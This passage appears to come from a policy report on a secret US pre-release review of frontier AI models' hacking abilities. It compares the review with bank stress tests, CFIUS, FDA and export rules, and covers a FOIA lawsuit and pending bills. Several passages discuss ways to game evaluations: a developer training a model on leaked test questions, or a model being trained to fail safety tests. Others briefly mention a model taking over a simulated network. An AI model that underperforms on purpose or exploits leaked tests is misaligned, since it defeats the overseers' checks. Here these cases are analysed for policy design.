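| Federal Reserve stress tests of banks | Scenarios, each bank's results and, since October 2025, the full models | Banks' detailed loan data | From the published models and scenarios |
| Foreign investment review | Regulations, deadlines and yearly statistics | Filings and intelligence assessments | Talks with staff and a draft filing |
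| Medical device review | Guidance, technical standards and summaries of decisions | Unannounced products and trade secrets | Written feedback and a private meeting |
| Export classification | The control list, including numerical limits | Most individual rulings | A written ruling on one product |
| Disclosure of software flaws | A charter with criteria and deadlines | The flaws and the individual decisions | None |

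### Bank stress tests

For more than a decade the Federal Reserve kept much of its stress test secret from banks, and then it decided to publish. Each year the Fed estimates how much capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) every large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. Twenty-one models combine the recession scenario with the bank's own data to project its income and losses over nine quarters. The projected fall in the bank's capital ratio, plus a year of planned dividends, determines how much extra capital it has to hold. Holding more capital leaves less money for shareholders, so banks have a strong reason to game the test.

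In *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019), the Federal Reserve said it would publish some important equations, the main variables and the losses its models predicted for sample groups of loans. It withheld the remaining details because a bank could use them to improve its result without reducing its risks. It also worried that banks would concentrate in the assets the models favored, or copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, in which case they might all miss the same danger. The Fed did publish each bank's results, and reported that doing so had strengthened confidence, although analysts had warned before the first stress test in 2009 that it would be destabilizing.

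Some commenters on the 2019 policy wanted the Fed to give banks extra detail without publishing it. The Fed refused, because its practice was to tell banks only what it also told the public about the test. This secrecy may have been frustrating, but it did not give one bank an advantage over another. The White House, by contrast, told companies things about the framework that it did not tell the public.

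In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would open its stress test models to the public. Business groups sued it the same month, claiming that the secrecy broke federal rulemaking law, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) then put every model's equations, coefficients, assumptions and known limitations out for comment. It also proposed a yearly calendar, with draft scenarios by 15 October, at least 30 days for comments and final scenarios by 15 February.

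Under the proposal, the Fed would have to invite comments on a model change only if the change is material. The Fed defined a material change as one that moves any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. The agencies that run pre-release review could use a similar rule for the framework and take comments only on changes that would affect a developer's schedule or obligations.

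The Fed also found a way to make its stress tests harder to game without hiding the models. Banks with large trading businesses face a simulated market crash, which the Fed applies to whatever they held on one date. A bank that knew the date could sell its riskiest holdings the day before and buy them back afterwards. The proposal let the Fed pick any date from a full year instead of five months, and announce it only after the year had ended. According to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, these banks also face two market shocks a year under the final rules, and the one that causes the larger loss counts. The equivalent for AI would be to publish how a hacking test works and pick the tasks from a large secret pool.

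Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former head of bank supervision, voted against the changes. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would shift into assets whose risks the models underestimate. He also expected one-sided comments, because banks would object only to changes that raised their requirements. According to Barr, three of the revised models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the previous two tests. The Fed expected a change to another model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last. He also noted that the Fed could not make the models secret again if publishing them proved to be a mistake.

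Barr had predicted that public comment would slow the stress tests, and his prediction soon gained some support. In February 2026 the Fed moved to keep banks' existing capital requirements instead of updating them with that year's results. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called those requirements outdated and blamed the comment process.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules closely follow the proposal, according to 鲍. They also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028 so that the average includes only models on which the public has had a chance to comment. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Christopher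 Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the test is becoming too hollow to set capital requirements. He would instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses.

It is too early to tell whether publication will make the stress tests better or worse. Barr noted that the Fed expected more gaming but had not estimated how much. The main historical warning is the stress test run by the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and fully disclosed its test. A commenter on the Fed's 2019 policy cited a study finding that this disclosure had made the test ineffective. Both companies met the test's requirement until shortly before the government took them over in 2008. But the office had also let its model go out of date as the mortgage market changed, so publication was probably not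 the only reason the test was ineffective.

The comparison with the Fed is a stronger argument for publishing the framework than for publishing the classified benchmarks. A good hacking test could help someone train a hacking model, whereas the Fed's equations don't help anyone rob a bank. A developer could also train a model on leaked test questions in days, while a bank needs months to change its loans substantially. The Fed's schedule would be too slow for AI models, since it leaves four months between draft and final scenarios, and only five months passed between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

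### Clearance that lasts

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Like the order's review, its review is voluntary for most companies, but a 2018 law made filing compulsory for some deals, mainly those involving sensitive technology.

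The law keeps companies' filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States confidential and exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act, and the intelligence agencies' assessment of the buyer is usually classified. But anyone can read the regulations, which went through public comment. They specify which deals the committee covers and limit a review to 45 days and an investigation, normally, to 45 more. If the committee refers a deal to the president, he has another 15 days to decide. Before filing, companies can talk to the committee's staff and submit a draft for comments.

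Companies file voluntarily largely because clearance protects them afterwards. The government generally cannot reopen a cleared deal unless the companies gave it false or incomplete information or seriously broke a condition they had agreed to. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did not have this protection because it bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without filing. The committee began to investigate two years later, and in August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to divest TikTok's American operations.

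Pre-release review offers developers no such protection. In June, Commerce restricted an Anthropic model that the government had already tested. Protection after clearance would make review more attractive, particularly to small developers. In the earlier example, review cut the chance of a restriction from 25% to 5% for a model above the threshold. If clearance removed the remaining 5%, the small developer would break even on submitting its model when it estimated a 67% chance of being above the threshold, instead of 83%. For the large developer, the break-even estimate would fall from 20% to 16%.

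Officials would have good reason to resist such a promise. The facts of a purchase are mostly settled when the committee approves it, but users can find a new jailbreak months after a model launches, and developers keep changing their models. The government could instead promise that, for a fixed period, it would not restrict one version of a model over anything it had already tested. This would have helped Anthropic only if officials had tested the same kind of jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found.

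CFIUS also shows that published rules can leave the standard vague. Its regulations define many terms in detail but not "national security", and the committee seldom explains its decisions publicly. The leaked account of the framework also uses "national security" without defining it. Companies can tolerate a vague standard more easily when they also get a deadline and a lasting decision.

### Asking for an answer in writing

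The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical device makers both public rules and private advice. It publishes guidance on the evidence it expects for many kinds of device, usually after releasing a draft for comment, and lists the technical standards it accepts. A company can then ask specific questions in a "Pre-Submission", such as whether a planned clinical study would be large enough. The FDA answers in writing and can also hold a meeting, which it aims to do within about 75 days. It keeps unannounced products confidential.

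A company can rely on this advice to some extent, because the FDA intends to stand by it unless the company's plans change or a new safety question comes up, but the advice is not an approval. A company that never asks for a meeting can still read the public guidance. ONCD's private briefings would be much easier to defend if they also supplemented a public document.

Published rules have not prevented bad decisions about medical devices, but outsiders could investigate what went wrong. In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal-on-metal hip implant because it was similar enough to devices already on the market, and the manufacturer recalled it in 2010. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's clearance through decades of earlier devices. Outsiders could not do the same for an AI model that the NSA's director wrongly determined to be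 below the threshold.

The FDA also has a way to handle changes to a product after review, a problem the three leading developers raised about A/B tests. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The plan describes the changes and how the company will test them, and updates that stay within it don't need a new review. A frontier developer could similarly agree in advance that it may adjust a model's tone or speed without a new review, but must get one if it gives the model better hacking tools.

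However, the FDA's process would be far too slow for frontier AI. The agency took 20 months to finalize its draft guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices. The sensitive information also differs, since a device maker's trade secrets can help a competitor, but the FDA's guidance on testing a heart monitor would not help anyone hurt a patient.

Export classification is closer to what a developer needs to find out whether its model is covered. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, publishes a list of controlled items, often with numerical limits. A company unsure where its product belongs can send BIS the specifications and get a written classification. The regulations set a target of 14 days for a classification and 30 days for an advisory opinion on what a rule means, but answers often take longer. BIS keeps most rulings private but posts some advisory opinions without identifying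 the company.

Developers can already ask for a determination under the order, but the leaks do not show whether they get the answer in writing or how soon. A deadline like BIS's would let a developer ask shortly before finishing a model and still plan its launch. However, a written ruling applies only to the rules as they stand, and BIS can still impose a new license requirement through an "is informed" letter. The June directive came despite three published opinions on cloud software.

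A hacking test is also harder to apply than most entries on the control list. An engineer can usually measure a chip's speed and get the same result as BIS, but a model's score varies with the test setup, so a developer and the NSA could disagree in good faith about the same model.

BIS's experience with chips is some of the best evidence for keeping an exact threshold secret. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two published limits, on computing power and on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The A800 was legal to sell and still very useful for training AI. BIS took a year to rewrite the limits and close the gap. If BIS had kept the limits secret, Nvidia could not have designed a chip to fit just below them, but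 it also would not have known which chips it could lawfully sell.

BIS briefly published a threshold for AI models as well. A rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack, but a developer could calculate it without a security clearance or consulting the government.

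### A public charter for secret decisions

When the US government discovers a flaw in widely used software, it must either tell the manufacturer, who can fix it, or keep the flaw secret so that spies or police can use it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs this choice. Knowledge of such a flaw is at least as dangerous as anything in the classified benchmarks, since one unfixed flaw can let an attacker into thousands of networks. The NSA, which makes determinations under the order, also helps run this process by providing its secretariat.

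The White House published the charter in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world with a leaked hacking tool widely attributed to the NSA. Before the charter came out, the public had only a partly blacked-out version of an earlier document, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had obtained through a lawsuit.

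The charter names the agencies that take part and sets deadlines, such as five working days for an agency to declare an interest in a flaw. It also lists the considerations they must weigh, including how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. The flaws and the arguments about each one stay secret. Officials could similarly publish who takes part in pre-release review, how they decide and when, while keeping the tests classified.

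The charter has allowed outsiders to criticise the process but not to check how well it works. For example, readers noticed that agreements with outside partners can exempt a flaw from the normal procedure, which might create an incentive to buy flaws on secret terms. An unclassified summary later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it omitted how many the government had kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the proportion disclosed.

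Publishing the charter for this process carried less risk than publishing pre-release review criteria would. Software makers do not apply to the process and cannot change their products to get a better decision, so they cannot use the charter to game it. For the same reason, the charter gives them no advance guidance. A manufacturer hears from the government only if officials decide to disclose the flaw.

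### What AI testers publish

Britain's AI Security Institute faces almost the same information problem as the NSA but publishes much more, including a detailed report on Mythos Preview. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other testers can use the same basic tools. The institute has become more open about which models it tests. In its first results, published in May 2024, it referred to the five models only by colors.

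The institute still holds back test questions that could help someone cause serious harm, and it gives developers more detailed findings than it publishes. Developers get guidance from working with its staff, though the terms of their testing agreements are mostly private.

The institute can publish more easily because much less depends on its results. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release, and Britain does not restrict a model's launch for scoring above a threshold, so developers have little reason to train a model to fail the institute's tests. If Britain attached a month's delay to a certain score, the institute might have to be more careful about what it publishes. Its reports are good evidence that an agency can safely describe a hacking test, but weaker evidence that this is safe when companies want to avoid a high score.

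CAISSI also publishes advice on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November. In the title, "SI" means AI. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with an AI system and what they can do without it. In a typical study, researchers might give beginners a difficult laboratory task, let half of them use a model and compare the two groups.

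Uplift matters to pre-release review because a model can be dangerous without being able to finish an attack alone. If a model completes only 10 steps of a 32-step attack by itself but helps a moderately skilled criminal complete all 32, a test of the model alone would miss most of the danger. It is unclear whether the classified benchmarks include people working with models. The order refers only to the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", which could cover what models do alone or what they help people do.

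The public can comment on the draft for 90 days, a month longer than the order allowed for writing the whole framework. The centre had taken comments until 31 March 2026 on a related draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced. One useful response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), gave the centre researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Reliability could easily affect a determination. For example, Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, which testers could have counted as a success, a failure or a score of 30%.

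The centre can wait for comments because these drafts contain general methods and set no threshold for any company, so an outdated method doesn't delay a launch. The agencies could not spend 90 days consulting on every change to the classified benchmarks, but they could ask for comments on questions that change more slowly, such as how to treat refusals or how many attempts a model should get.

### Outside assessors and published criteria for partners

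The proposal the Federation of American Scientists published in October would keep the benchmarks classified. The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centres to assess the NSA's standards, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA.

The Federation considers the extra cost manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. It compares the plan to FedRAMP, the program for approving cloud services for government use, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials make the final decision. But FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months. FedRAMP assessors also work from published security requirements, while assessors under the Federation's plan would check secret ones, so the public would have to trust them as well as the NSA.

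The delay depends on what the centres assess. They could examine the benchmarks and scoring rules once or twice a year without using up any of a developer's 30 days. If they also examined every model, they would need to finish within that period or extend it. The Federation's proposal refers to assessing both standards and developers' models. Examining only the benchmarks and scoring rules would take much less work and would still catch errors that affect every determination, such as a bad rule for counting refusals, but it would miss a mistake in testing one particular model.

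The centres do not depend on developers, but their independence from the government is more doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that such centres depend on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them, which is supposed to help them give objective advice. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already sponsors several likely candidates. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that an important test was badly designed. Congress could reduce this problem by having another department choose the assessors, or by requiring the assessors to send their findings to a congressional committee too.

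Another Federation of American Scientists memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditing firms and assign them to developers, funded by fees from companies that opt in. Because the body would assign the auditors, a developer could not pick a lenient one. The auditors also would not depend on a Defense Department contract. But the fees might not raise enough money, and the firms would need staff with security clearances to see the classified benchmarks. The plan is better suited to unclassified tests, which more auditors could start sooner.

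Publishing criteria for trusted partners would cost less and carry less risk than either kind of assessment. The Federation wants criteria based on function, so an organisation could qualify because it runs a power grid or maintains widely used software. A rural hospital could then find out whether it was eligible and what security it needed. Officials would not have to name the partners.

NIST would still need staff to write the criteria, and someone would have to check the applicants. The criteria might also need to change as models improve, because a utility with adequate security for one model could be too vulnerable to hold a more powerful one. The criteria would not eliminate favoritism either, because if several hundred organisations qualified and a developer could support only 50 partners, the developer and the government would still have to choose among them.

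## Could courts or Congress bring the framework into the open?

The agencies don't need anyone's permission to publish the framework. If they keep refusing, a judge could order them to release it, or Congress could demand a copy or replace the framework with a public law. By early December 2026, a lawsuit had produced a list of the withheld records but not the framework's text, and the main bill in Congress had not passed the House.

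### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August, three days after companies had seen it. It sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to ONCD, the Treasury, the export bureau BIS and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The group asked for the framework's text, the names of companies taking part or considered for it, and the legal authority behind it. It also requested the equivalent records for GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order created.

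ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in federal court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the records are losing value within weeks because new models keep going through a review that nobody outside can check. It asks for an injunction ordering the agencies to hand over the records by 30 September. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) concedes that such injunctions are uncommon, but cites cases in which judges ordered quick releases of records about a census and an impeachment while those were still under way.

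The government's first response came quickly, but officials had blacked out almost all of the 132 pages that OSTP released in September. Marcus learned little from them except that science adviser Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request covering the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programs. On 30 October, ONCD refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

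The list of withheld records is more informative than the 132 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners were "cleared" for early access are dated between 25 June and 17 September. The earliest probably concern GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, since OpenAI's preview and Commerce's partial relief for Anthropic both came on 26 June. But the latest was sent more than six weeks after officials finished the framework, which is the best public evidence that they kept approving partners afterward. The list names no models, however, and does not show whether the NSA's director made a formal determination. The word "cleared" is also hard to reconcile with the White House's position that it does not grant approvals.

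The only record ONCD identified on the framework's legal authority is a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump canceled the first signing. The draft includes a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Either the government never wrote a separate legal analysis of the framework, or the search missed it. A truly voluntary program may not need much legal authority, but one that controls which customers get a product would need more. The list also has no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms, so Protect Democracy could challenge the search as well as the refusals.

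Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusals as of 6 November, and none has become publicly known since. Judges usually decide these cases from written arguments and sworn statements, and they can read disputed records in private. A decision could take many months even though the text is only seven pages long, and the government could appeal. The request covers only the July text, so the group would probably have to ask again for any later version.

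### Which White House offices the law covers

The Freedom of Information Act covers some White House offices, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that it does not cover the president's immediate staff or units whose only job is to advise him. OSTP has its own regulations for handling requests under the Act, and ONCD (2026) proposed similar ones in March. ONCD answered Protect Democracy by claiming exemptions and did not deny that the Act applied to it, so whether the Act covers ONCD is unlikely to decide the case.

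The Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who helped revive the order, or the National Security Council. The public cannot request records that only they hold until five years after the president leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034. If the council's staff took over running the review from ONCD, the public could not request much of the new paperwork until then.

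Protect Democracy did not sue the NSA, probably with good reason. The act covers the agency, but a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. Someone who wants to know how its director makes determinations would have a better chance requesting copies held by the Treasury or ONCD.

### How the exemptions apply

ONCD is relying on four of the act's nine exemptions, including one for information that another law keeps secret. The other three apply quite differently to each layer of secrecy.

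| Exemption | Tests and threshold | Framework | Results and partners for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Strong | Depends on whether an official properly classified it | Strong for detailed scores, weaker for partners' names |
| Trade secrets and confidential business information | Weak, because the government wrote them | Weak, for the same reason | Strong for what the company supplied |
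| Internal deliberation | Strong for drafts only | Strong for the agencies' drafts, weak for the final text | Strong for staff advice, weak for the decision |

The court case does not cover the tests or the threshold. The order requires a classified process for them, and Protect Democracy told the court that it was not asking for classified information.

The framework is the difficult case. Protect Democracy argues that the order calls for classified benchmarks but not a classified framework. That helps its case but doesn't settle it, because an official with the right authority can classify a document that the order left unclassified. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this even after someone has requested the document, if a senior official takes part and considers that document individually. ONCD would then have to show who classified the framework, when and at what level.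 In its letter, ONCD predicted "grave damage", which does not quite match any of the three levels. The standard for top secret is "exceptionally grave damage", and for secret it is "serious damage". The mismatch may be careless drafting. Judges rarely second-guess a plausible prediction of harm to national security, but they can more easily question a missing date or signature.

Showing the framework to companies weakens some of these claims more than others, but it does not by itself defeat a claim that the document is classified. For that, the federal appeals court in Washington requires proof that the government officially made the same specific information public, and neither a closed briefing nor a leak to Axios meets that test. The briefing is still awkward for ONCD, because if officials classified the framework afterwards, they would have to explain why releasing a text they had recently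 shown to outsiders would now be dangerous.

The briefing does much more to weaken the claim of internal deliberation. That exemption covers communications within and between agencies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to papers that Indian tribes had sent to the Interior Department while pursuing their own claims to water. AI companies similarly have their own interests in the framework. The exemption also normally protects only the discussion that leads to a policy, and a White House official told reporters in August that the framework was complete.

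ONCD has a better argument in the presidential communications privilege, which can also protect final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. Even people outside the government saw the framework. It also looks less like advice to the president because three departments were responsible for writing it.

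By the same reasoning, the edits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google submitted in July may be easier to obtain than the agencies' own drafts, because the companies are not agencies. The companies could still claim that the edits contained confidential business information. Protect Democracy's narrowed request does not include the edits, so someone would have to file a new request.

The fourth exemption rests on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. The framework instead went from the government to the companies. The law might cover a passage based on a company's warning about an attack, but it seems unlikely to cover all seven pages. A list of customers is not obviously a threat indicator either.

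ONCD has a stronger claim to business confidentiality for the partners' names. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company generally needs to show only that it keeps the information private, and perhaps that the government promised to do so too. Most companies keep their customer lists private. The claim is weaker for any partner that a developer has already named publicly, as Anthropic named its launch partners in April. It would not cover the government's own criteria for choosing partners.

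Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. ONCD claims that none of the 60 pages contains such a part. Of its claims about the framework, this one may be the most likely to fail, because a rule that officials must log their access to a model would tell an attacker very little. Protect Democracy's most realistic hope is therefore to get a partly redacted copy of the framework.

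Neither the lawsuit nor the framework would explain the June directive against Anthropic. A request for Commerce's files on the directive would face a separate secrecy provision in the 2018 export control law. FOIA Advisor (2026), a site that follows public records cases, reports that a court recently rejected a requester's reading of that provision.

### What Congress has asked for

The five Democratic senators who wrote to the White House just before the August meeting also asked the administration to work with Congress on a law. They reportedly argued that Americans and leading AI companies needed clear rules instead of temporary orders that kept changing. Their 30-day deadline for an answer passed in early September, and no answer is publicly known.

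The administration risks little by ignoring the senators, because they belong to the minority party and a letter has no legal force. A committee could subpoena the framework, but its majority normally decides whether to do so. Congress could also make publication a condition of funding, or require it in the yearly defense bill.

If a member of Congress obtained a copy of the framework, they could read it into the record without risking prosecution, because the Constitution protects what members say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971 with part of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. None of the companies briefed in August is known to have given Congress a copy, and it is unclear whether they were allowed to keep one.

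### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create its own public rules whether or not the White House releases anything. Its main sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who introduced it on 23 July, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers.

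The bill would license independent organisations to check each of the largest developers, according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports it. They would judge whether the developer's own safety plan, if followed, was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. The law would not set a test score, and King likes this approach because the checks can change as models do. The drawback for a developer is that "adequate" is about as vague as the terms in the leaked framework. But the developer could read the law and talk to the auditor, whose license would depend on doing the job properly.

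Large developers would also have to publish their safety plans and reports on their models' risks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The bill would establish CAISI in statute, and the developers' auditors would report to it. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have had the Secretary of Commerce appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

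The FRONTIER Act and the order would cover different companies. The bill bases coverage on how much a developer spends on AI research, according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, while the order bases it on how well a model can hack. A small company whose model was unusually good at hacking could exceed the NSA's threshold but avoid the bill's heaviest duties. The classified tests might therefore still be needed if the bill passed, and the NSA could keep running them alongside the public audits.

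The bill's prospects for 2026 are poor. In early September it was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee was also due to consider it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face break-in, hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). No House vote on the FRONTIER Act is known since then. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

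The FRONTIER Act also has competition. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. The bill least like the FRONTIER Act is a House "kill switch" bill from July, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such a law would openly give officials the kind of power that Commerce drew from export controls in June, which would settle whether that power exists. But the public would know when officials could use it only if the law also made them publish their criteria.

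### A civilian agency or the NSA

Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". There are practical reasons to agree with her. The NSA's special secrecy law would not cover a civilian agency, which would answer mainly to committees that hold most of their hearings in public, while the intelligence committees usually meet in private. CAISI, a civilian centre, has published useful results about hacking tests.

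But a law that moved the review to Commerce without requiring publication might change very little, because civilian agencies can keep secrets too. ONCD, which refused to release the framework, is a civilian office, and so is the Commerce bureau that sent Anthropic a confidential letter. CAISI stopped publishing for about six weeks because officials told it to.

The case for the NSA is that it knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. It knows which flaws foreign governments are exploiting, and it already has cleared staff and secure networks. A civilian centre with about 30 employees would need years to build the same expertise, or would have to borrow it. A test written without the NSA's intelligence might also miss the attacks that matter most. These are good reasons for the NSA to write and run the tests, but much weaker reasons for it to control the procedure, since setting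 a deadline or an appeal process takes no special knowledge of hacking.

### What state laws reveal

California already makes large AI developers publish some of what the federal government withholds. The main duties under its law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety plan that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

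These laws could reveal that a federal review took place, but probably not much about it. California's law is unclear on whether the NSA or CAISI would count as an outside evaluator. Companies can also black out information to protect national security or comply with federal law, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. If a company said it had removed a passage about testing to protect national security, that would strongly suggest a federal review. This requirement makes OpenAI's silence about any US government review of GPT-6 Astra a little more informative, though the company may not regard a federal agency as an outside evaluator.

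A state cannot make the NSA or ONCD publish anything. It can obtain only what companies know, and they may not know their own scores on the classified benchmarks. State lawmakers are working without the federal text. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that Josh Becker, a California state senator, gave a sworn statement supporting the group's request for an injunction.

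Federal law could override (preempt) the state laws. The White House framework cannot, because it is voluntary and Congress did not enact it. However, a December 2025 executive order pressured the states by directing the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and raising the possibility of using federal funds as leverage. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national rules instead of rules that vary by state. DLA Piper thought the June draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers.

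The effect on the public would depend on what replaced those laws. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main state requirements and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). If Congress copied the publication duties in full, the public would lose little and would gain the same information about developers outside California and New York. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state ones, 高 reported. If Congress overrode the state laws but left out the duty to describe outside testing, a developer could go through a federal review without having to disclose anything about it.
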